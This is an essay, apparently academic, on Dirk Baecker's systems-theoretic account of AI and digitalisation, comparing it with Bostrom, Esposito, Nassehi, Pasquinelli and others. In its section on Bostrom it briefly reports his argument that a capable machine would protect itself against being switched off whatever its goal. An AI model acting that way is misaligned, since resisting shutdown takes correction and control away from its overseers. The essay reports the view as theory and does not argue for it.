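The three middle essays of the 2019 book belong to debates about play, virtual life and the future of human beings. The festival talk on games was part of a programme called "Game Yourself", and the essay on intuition appeared in a volume on digitalisation and individualisation, according to Baecker's list of publications at Zeppelin Universität. Schäfer and colleagues treat the virtual as an ordinary part of everyday life and no longer as its opposite.

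Baecker briefly described his own hopes for such work on *Dirk Baecker*, a page on the website of the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. His favourite tool was Roam, a program for linking notes. He wanted an application by 2030 that would connect his database with other people's and show him sources and consequences he had overlooked. His worst nightmare, described in slightly garbled English, was an AI that replaced his judgement with its own.

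The hope and the nightmare differ in who decides what a finding is worth. In *Intelligence 4.0*, Baecker distinguishes moving within a given search space from being able to change it. A person who looks for lost keys only under the street lamp stays within the given space, but changes it by learning from the failed search and asking whether the keys are at home. When a participant in Dresden raised the use of unpredictability in art, Baecker made the related point that surprises alone were not enough, because it also mattered how people evaluated them.

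This division of labour depends on people questioning the forecasts. Krenn and colleagues warn that people are of limited use as a check on algorithms if they accept forecasts uncritically and do not consider that the software may contain gaps. In their summary of Baecker's essay, they call presence of mind the scarcest resource of the computer society.

In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker observes that a computer treats political, economic, religious and educational data alike. Modern societies learned to keep these matters apart, so that a school, for instance, judges pupils by their work and not by their parents' purchases. Digital data, however, can be combined according to any business model. Baecker thinks this undermines traditional institutions and favours enterprises that break up familiar bundles of data and see opportunities that others miss.

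### AI as a system of order and machines as actors

The Fraunhofer symposium asked whether artificial intelligence is a "system of social order". Baecker answers that it is one only if it finds a place in relation to the other kinds of intelligence, above all those of brains, minds and societies. At the end of the essay, he says one can answer the question only with the greatest caution, and describes people as apprentices in a new form of complexity.

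His caution follows from the argument about prediction. If events order themselves before an algorithm processes them, the algorithm depends on an order that others produce, although its forecasts then change that order. Baecker also expects that algorithms with greater freedom will have more reason to draw on what they find in living, mental and social systems, but he does not say why a freer machine could not ignore people. At the same time, he writes that machines are close to taking over their own design from humans.

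Baecker is more open about whether machines can act. He attributes the idea that only humans can act, and not gods, spirits, animals or plants, to humanist self-overestimation, and he regards his own restriction to human actors as provisional. In a note, he describes behaviour as practical and possibly uninterpreted, action as meaningful with reference to observers, and experience as meaningful with reference to self-observation. By these definitions, a machine might count as an actor fairly early, once others treat what it does as meaningful, but it would count as having experiences only if it observed itself. Baecker does not draw this conclusion, and he gives no test for when a machine counts as an actor.

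### Communicating with computers in "Digitalisierung"

In his 2026 book, Baecker writes that the long effort to measure computers against human intelligence was misleading, and he wants to replace the Turing test with a "Durkheim test". Alan Turing asked whether people could mistake a machine for a human being. The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star named the Durkheim test after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. It tests whether a machine can fit cooperatively into social systems, including conversations with people, which a program could do without resembling a person.

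Baecker thinks that making a machine capable of communication may be the harder task, and cites Luhmann's conjecture that engineers might find it easier to give a machine consciousness. He adds that thinking fast does not enable anyone to take part in an open conversation, and that Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA managed only because it answered every remark with a seemingly empathetic question. ELIZA is a weak example for a book of 2026, since language models now answer questions, follow a change of subject and correct themselves. A better question for the Durkheim test is whether they cooperate, in the sense that people can form expectations of them and they of people, which fluent answers alone do not establish.

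Baecker has also changed his definition of digitalisation. It now starts with the conversion of analogue into digital data, which separates a fact from its surroundings and turns it into something machines can store, transmit and compare. The data include the sale of the cheese but not the chat at the counter. Feedback is still important, but it is now one part of a longer process in which digital media connect the original situation with the calculation and the calculation with its use. In *Digitalisation* (2026), its English description of the book, Suhrkamp calls society the spanner in the works of this process.

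Baecker's description of machines has also become more accurate. In *Intelligence 4.0*, he wrote that machines, for now, calculate in binary if/then terms and that true complexity exists only in the analogue world. This fitted badly with his own distinction between symbolic programs and learning ones, since a neural network uses graded weights even on binary hardware. In *Digitalisierung*, he describes machine learning models as stochastic and adopts Gregory Bateson's formula that stochastics is chance plus selection.

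This better answers the puzzle of the first essay. Suppose that a customer who bought the cheese last week has a 65% chance of buying it again, and one who did not has a 15% chance of buying it. If 80% of customers bought it in the first week, on average 55% will buy it in the second, 42.5% in the third and 36.25% in the fourth, with the share approaching 30%. The share would also approach 30% if it started below that figure. Each purchase is a matter of chance, but habit limits the chances and produces a stable pattern. Baecker calls this self-limitation of chance the self-organisation of the phenomenon.

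Baecker's "calculus of the situation" is meant to relate organic, mental, social and technical systems to one another. He presents it as a demonstration, though not a proof, that social life is incalculable. The two probabilities in the cheese model, for example, produce a reliable 30% only as long as they stay the same, but a customer who hears about them may decide to buy something else.

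## Rival accounts and the book's reception

Baecker begins his first essay by rejecting the idea that intelligence is a single thing of which machines may soon have more than people. This idea has careful defenders. Several sociologists share his doubts but describe machines differently than he does, as partners in communication or as products of society and labour.

### Intelligence on a single scale

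The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the most exact version of the single scale in 2007, in "Universal Intelligence". They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. Their formula adds up the agent's success in all computable environments:

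```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)
```

V is agent π's expected reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 0.9 in the simplest, 0.2 in the next and 0 in the last has a weighted total of 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three has 0.525 and counts as more intelligent. The measure's main attraction is that the result doesn't depend on whether either of them has nerves, thoughts or circuits.

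The ranking depends on the programming language. If the longer descriptions took three and four bits in another language, the specialist would win by 0.475 to about 0.41. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that this dependence makes the measure subjective. Their result fits Baecker's doubt that different kinds of achievement add up to one quantity. But an agent that does worse than its rival in every environment ranks lower whatever the weights.

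The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on this kind of all-round superiority. In *Superintelligenz* (2014), the German edition of *Superintelligence*, he calls any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest a superintelligence. Judging such a machine superior would not require a common scale, because it would beat people at nearly every item on the list. Bostrom also allows for collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds work together as in a firm or a scientific community, so he does not simply overlook social intelligence.

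Baecker answers this position only in general terms. In the essay that Krenn and colleagues printed, he puts "singular" in quotation marks when he mentions machines suddenly overtaking human intelligence, and then questions whether human intelligence is one thing. Bostrom could accept this point and compare the parts one by one. Baecker could give a better answer using Luhmann's theory. Even if a machine predicts both neighbours' remarks better than they can, it is not a better conversation than theirs, because the conversation is not competing with it. But someone who had to negotiate with the machine would still be at a disadvantage.

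According to the description of Baecker's book on a bookseller's page, machine intelligence can surpass the human mind in certain respects. He and Bostrom therefore disagree about what this means more than about whether it happens. Baecker had taken up the subject before, in a blog post of 1 February 2017 that Zeppelin Universität lists as "Superintelligenz, und die Plastizität des Menschen" ("Superintelligence, and the Plasticity of Human Beings"). Plasticity complicates the idea of machines overtaking people, because if people change as they live with machines, the human level that machines would have to surpass changes too.

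Bostrom also uses the word "orthogonality", but for a different idea. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine might care only about making paper clips. Baecker ties intelligence more closely to a particular problem, because under his definition an intelligent system keeps reproducing its own problem. Yet Bostrom expects a capable machine to protect itself whatever its goal, because it could not pursue that goal if someone switched it off. If he is right, an assigned goal could eventually give a machine a problem of its own, which would bring the machine much closer to meeting Baecker's definition.

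### Communication without intelligence

Elena Esposito, an Italian sociologist who also took her doctorate under Luhmann, thinks it is a mistake to compare algorithms with intelligence at all. In *Artificial Communication* (2022), she argues that algorithms became useful when programmers stopped trying to make them think like people. Translation programs, for example, improved when they drew on millions of existing translations instead of rules meant to capture an understanding of the sentence.

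Esposito starts from Luhmann's separation of minds and communication. If nobody can look into anyone else's mind, conversation does not depend on knowing that the other party thinks. It needs a partner whose answers are informative and could have been different. A doll does not meet this condition, because the child supplies both sides. A search engine does better, she argues, because its ranking draws on links that other people have chosen to make. The user therefore encounters their unpredictability in processed form, which she calls "virtual contingency".

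Baecker agrees with much of this. In his conference paper *Form und Medium der Digitalisierung*, he includes "new kinds of participants" in communication among the matters sociologists have only begun to study. In his January 2025 essay on Pasquinelli's history of AI, he wrote that machines had presumably passed the Durkheim test of being useful in a community's work, although he put the word for "take part" in quotation marks. Unlike Esposito, he attributes to machines an intelligence of their own. She would place the intelligence in the exchange between users and algorithms, whereas his model has several systems that each contribute something different.

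The case of AlphaZero favours Baecker here. This program, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, so its surprising moves did not come from other users. Esposito could reply that people still invented the games and that a surprising move is not yet a contribution to a conversation. Her account fits search engines and language models well, but it needs something more to explain the novelty of moves by a program like AlphaZero.

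### Patterns older than the computer

Armin Nassehi, a Munich sociologist who also works with Luhmann's theory, asks in *Muster* ("Patterns", 2019) what problem digital technology solves. He opens by admitting that he would be sceptical of a book promising a theory of the digital society if he had not written it himself. Sociologists have often named a whole society after one feature, although a "risk society" contains more than risks.

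Nassehi argues that modern society had a use for digital technology before the technology existed. According to a review from IRDT in Trier, *Buchrezension Armin Nassehi, Muster* (2020), he regards digitalisation as a response to a basic need for structure and order in an increasingly complex world. Lindemann (2020), in *Die Brutalität der Codes*, relates this need to functional differentiation, the division of modern society into areas such as law, science and the economy that each follow their own logic. No one can see the whole society from any one area, but its regularities show up in data.

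The findings of nineteenth-century statisticians illustrate the argument. The numbers of marriages and suicides in a country changed little from year to year, although people had private reasons for both. A government office could find such a pattern with paper forms, and a computer can find it faster and with more data. Chapter headings in Nassehi's book describe empirical social research as pattern recognition and society as "material for digitalisation".

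This is close to Baecker's claim that events have an order before an algorithm processes them, though the two differ in emphasis. According to a comparison from Goethe-Universität Frankfurt, Nassehi is interested in how society deciphers its own basic rules by digital means, while Baecker is concerned with how digital hyperactivity entangles social relationships, reduces them to projects and subjects them to constant checks. Nassehi warns against equating the digital with a general loosening of social forms, and suspects that talk of projects follows society's descriptions of itself too closely.

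Baecker reviewed Nassehi's *Muster* within weeks of its publication, in Soziopolis' *Auf dem Weg zu einer Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* (2019) ("On the Way to a Theory of the Digital Society"). Their theories could differ over feedback, which is how Baecker defines digitalisation. If a forecast only reveals a pattern, publishing the forecast should not change the pattern. But if customers buy more cheese because they read on a sign that others do, the program has helped to make the pattern it finds next. Nassehi's theory can accommodate this too, since his second chapter deals with cybernetics and feedback. He explains better why digital technology spread so easily, while Baecker says more about what happens to people's behaviour afterwards.

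### Labour in the machine

Matteo Pasquinelli, an Italian philosopher of technology, seeks the origin of machine intelligence in work. He begins his 2018 catalogue essay, *Künstliche Intelligenz oder die Dämonisierung geistiger Arbeit*, by remarking that nobody in the late twentieth century would have called a lorry driver a mental worker. Attempts to automate driving have since shown how much perception and judgement the job requires. He also quotes the historian Simon Schaffer, who argued that machines could look intelligent only once the labour that kept them running had become invisible.

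In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli traces this relation back to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed calculating engines. Babbage noticed that dividing a job into steps lets an employer buy only as much skill as each step requires. Suppose a job takes two hours of skilled work at €40 an hour and eight hours of simple work at €15. Hiring one skilled person for the whole job costs €400, but dividing it between two people costs €200. The division also shows which steps are simple enough for a machine. Pasquinelli argues that calculating engines and, much later, neural networks copied forms of cooperation that already existed among workers.

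In his January 2025 review of the book's German translation, Baecker reports its account that Alan Turing imagined his intelligent machine as a hierarchy. Mathematicians would analyse the problems, others would design the procedures, and assistants, often called "girls", would enter the data. This labour persists in a similar hierarchy between programmers in rich countries and poorly paid data workers in the Global South. In *The Nooscope manifested* (2020), Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler call the result "knowledge extractivism", because the systems take knowledge from people who did not make it for that purpose.

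Baecker calls the book outstanding and accepts much of it. He writes that it takes a whole society to design a language model, just as it takes a village to raise a child. He regards technology as congealed but still living social life. But he doubts that the hierarchy in which the machines originated must last. He suggests that the success of AI might loosen it, and asks whether an eye that recognises patterns has to be an eye of surveillance. He already sees positions in the hierarchy changing places, provided that somebody or something connects the work at different levels.

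If technology is congealed social life, as Baecker agrees, it is no longer obvious why the 2019 book's formula for a single event puts the computer and society in separate brackets. Baecker can answer that a thing's origin does not determine how it works. Wage negotiations at a shipyard affect how an engine gets built, but they do not explain why it overheats at sea. This answer keeps the brackets separate, though Pasquinelli can still point out that someone owns the technology.

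### Machines that produce themselves

Systems theorists call a system "autopoietic" if it produces its own components, as a living cell does, and "allopoietic" if it produces something else, as a car factory does. Luhmann applied "autopoietic" to minds and society. Jan Tobias Fuhrmann considers extending the term to machines in "From Allopoietic to Autopoietic Algorithmic Systems" (title translated), a chapter of Groß and Jordan's *KI-Realitäten* (2023).

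There is a good case for the extension. Language models write text that later models learn from, and programs now write much of the code that engineers use to train later programs. The machines' dependence on power stations and chip factories is a weak objection within Luhmann's theory, which treats a consciousness as a system of its own even though it depends on a brain. A stronger objection is that people select the data, set the aims of training and decide when to stop, whereas a system that is closed in Luhmann's sense has to determine for itself which operation can follow the last.

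In *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, Vogd and Harth (2023), sociologists from Witten/Herdecke, where Baecker taught, develop a related idea from Gotthard Günther, whose logic Baecker also uses. They argue that sufficiently complex cybernetic systems inevitably develop peculiarities that nobody can calculate in advance, and compare such a machine to a child asked to tidy a room. Future machines might work on problems that currently seem insoluble and create new ones in the process, which is almost exactly what Baecker requires of an intelligent system.

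Vogd and Harth's argument depends on distinguishing data from information. Chinese characters on a sheet of paper are data for anyone, but what information they provide depends on the reader. One man may see a sign of life from his lover, and a secret policeman may see a reason to arrest a dissident, while a cat gets no information from them. Vogd and Harth conclude that a machine that selects what matters in its data also interprets from a standpoint. They call this a subjective component, but explicitly do not mean that the machine has intentions or conscious experience.

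In his essay in the volume by Krenn and colleagues, Baecker suggests that machines may now be repeating the evolution through which living, mental and social systems became autonomous, but faster and with people as trainers. In his essay on Pasquinelli, however, he says that AI calculates but does not distinguish. Vogd and Harth say that machines already distinguish the important from the unimportant.

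Baecker contradicts Vogd and Harth less than he seems to, because he uses "distinguish" in a stricter sense. For Vogd and Harth, a spam filter distinguishes simply by sorting messages into two groups. For Baecker, a system distinguishes only if repeatedly making the distinction also sets up and maintains that system. An immune system does this when it attacks foreign cells and so helps preserve its own body. A spam filter continues to exist even if it sorts badly, at least until somebody replaces it. By this standard, Baecker allows that a self-producing machine is possible but does not yet see one.

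### The Dresden workshop

A search found no reviews of the book, but it did not cover scholarly citations, so other researchers may have used the book more than this suggests. The only documented discussion is a workshop held on 11 February 2021 at the Schaufler Kolleg, a research programme on AI in Dresden. Richard Groß, a doctoral student there who later co-edited *KI-Realitäten*, wrote a report on the workshop, which TU Dresden published.

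Lukas Nehlsen asked whether scholars who write theories of AI and society must also commit themselves to one perspective, and so count only to one before they can count to five or more. The question is awkward for Baecker because he criticises other disciplines for doing this. His list of systems is itself sociological, and a physiologist might not choose its vocabulary of systems and environments.

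TU Dresden's report records no answer, but the first essay suggests one. In it, Baecker says that an observer determines the datum in his formula, and he describes cybernetics as one of the theories that also describe themselves. He could therefore admit that his theory is a communication within society, with a blind spot like any other. This would not refute the claim that there are several systems, because describing the other systems in communication does not turn them into communication. But it would mean that the choice of these particular five or six systems depends partly on who is counting.

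Ann-Kathrin Koster asked where power comes into the model, but the report again includes no reply. Luhmann treated power as a medium of communication, so Baecker could place it inside the bracket for society. But the depth of a bracket shows how much a system restricts an event, not who benefits or who could have arranged things differently. In the motorway driver example, the formula would look the same if the app's owner had taken money to send traffic past a particular petrol station. Pasquinelli's history addresses such questions directly, and Baecker's interest in hierarchy in 2025 partly addresses Koster's.

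The participants also discussed who or what decides that something is intelligent, and Lutz Hagen encouraged Baecker to think further about where he draws the boundaries between media epochs. These questions came from a friendly seminar and do not amount to a critical reception. The rivals described above did not write their theories as replies to the book either.

### Solved problems and reproduced problems

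The question of who decides what is intelligent has become more pressing since AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. If intelligence means solving problems, this is strong evidence for Bostrom's side, because mathematics has long counted as one of the hardest tests of human thought and machines are now overtaking people at it. Half of Baecker's definition supports the same conclusion. He holds that intelligence rises with the number of possibilities a system takes into account, and a proof is a selection from an enormous number of possible steps.

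The other half of Baecker's definition requires the system to reproduce its problem. Success with famous open problems cannot test this, because mathematicians supplied them. When a machine proves a conjecture, the proof usually raises further questions, but so far these become the next problems mainly in papers, seminars and conversations. Baecker could say that mathematics, as a social system, reproduces the problems and that the machine contributes solutions.

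It would be wrong to disqualify the machine merely because somebody else set the problem. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and nobody thinks less of his intelligence because the problem was not his own. Taken literally, the requirement is also too easy to satisfy. A short program can factorise a number, add one to it and start again. It keeps solving its problem and producing a new one for ever, but it is hardly more intelligent than a program that stops.

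Baecker's reason for the requirement excludes this program. In the essay printed by Krenn and colleagues, he writes that systems must provide their own supplies because they would otherwise lose their bearings in their environment. A body that stops finding food dies, but nothing comparable happens to the program if it gets a factor wrong. The requirement therefore concerns whether a system's survival depends on what it does, which is a real difference between an organism and most present software.

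Whether to call that difference "intelligence" is a choice of definition. Baecker and Bostrom could agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about the word, but they also have reason to expect different things of machines. For Legg and Hutter, posing good problems is one more task with a reward, perhaps the number of later papers that take up each problem, so a machine that is good at a very wide range of tasks should become good at this one too. Baecker's theory gives a reason to expect a gap here for as long as the machine has nothing at stake in what comes next.

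Mathematicians could test this by letting a group of AI agents choose their own questions for a year, with no list of problems and no reward for particular topics. If other researchers then took up the agents' questions as often as those of human colleagues, the single scale would gain considerable support. Baecker would have to accept that the agents reproduce their own problems, or explain why the credit belongs to the people who left them running.
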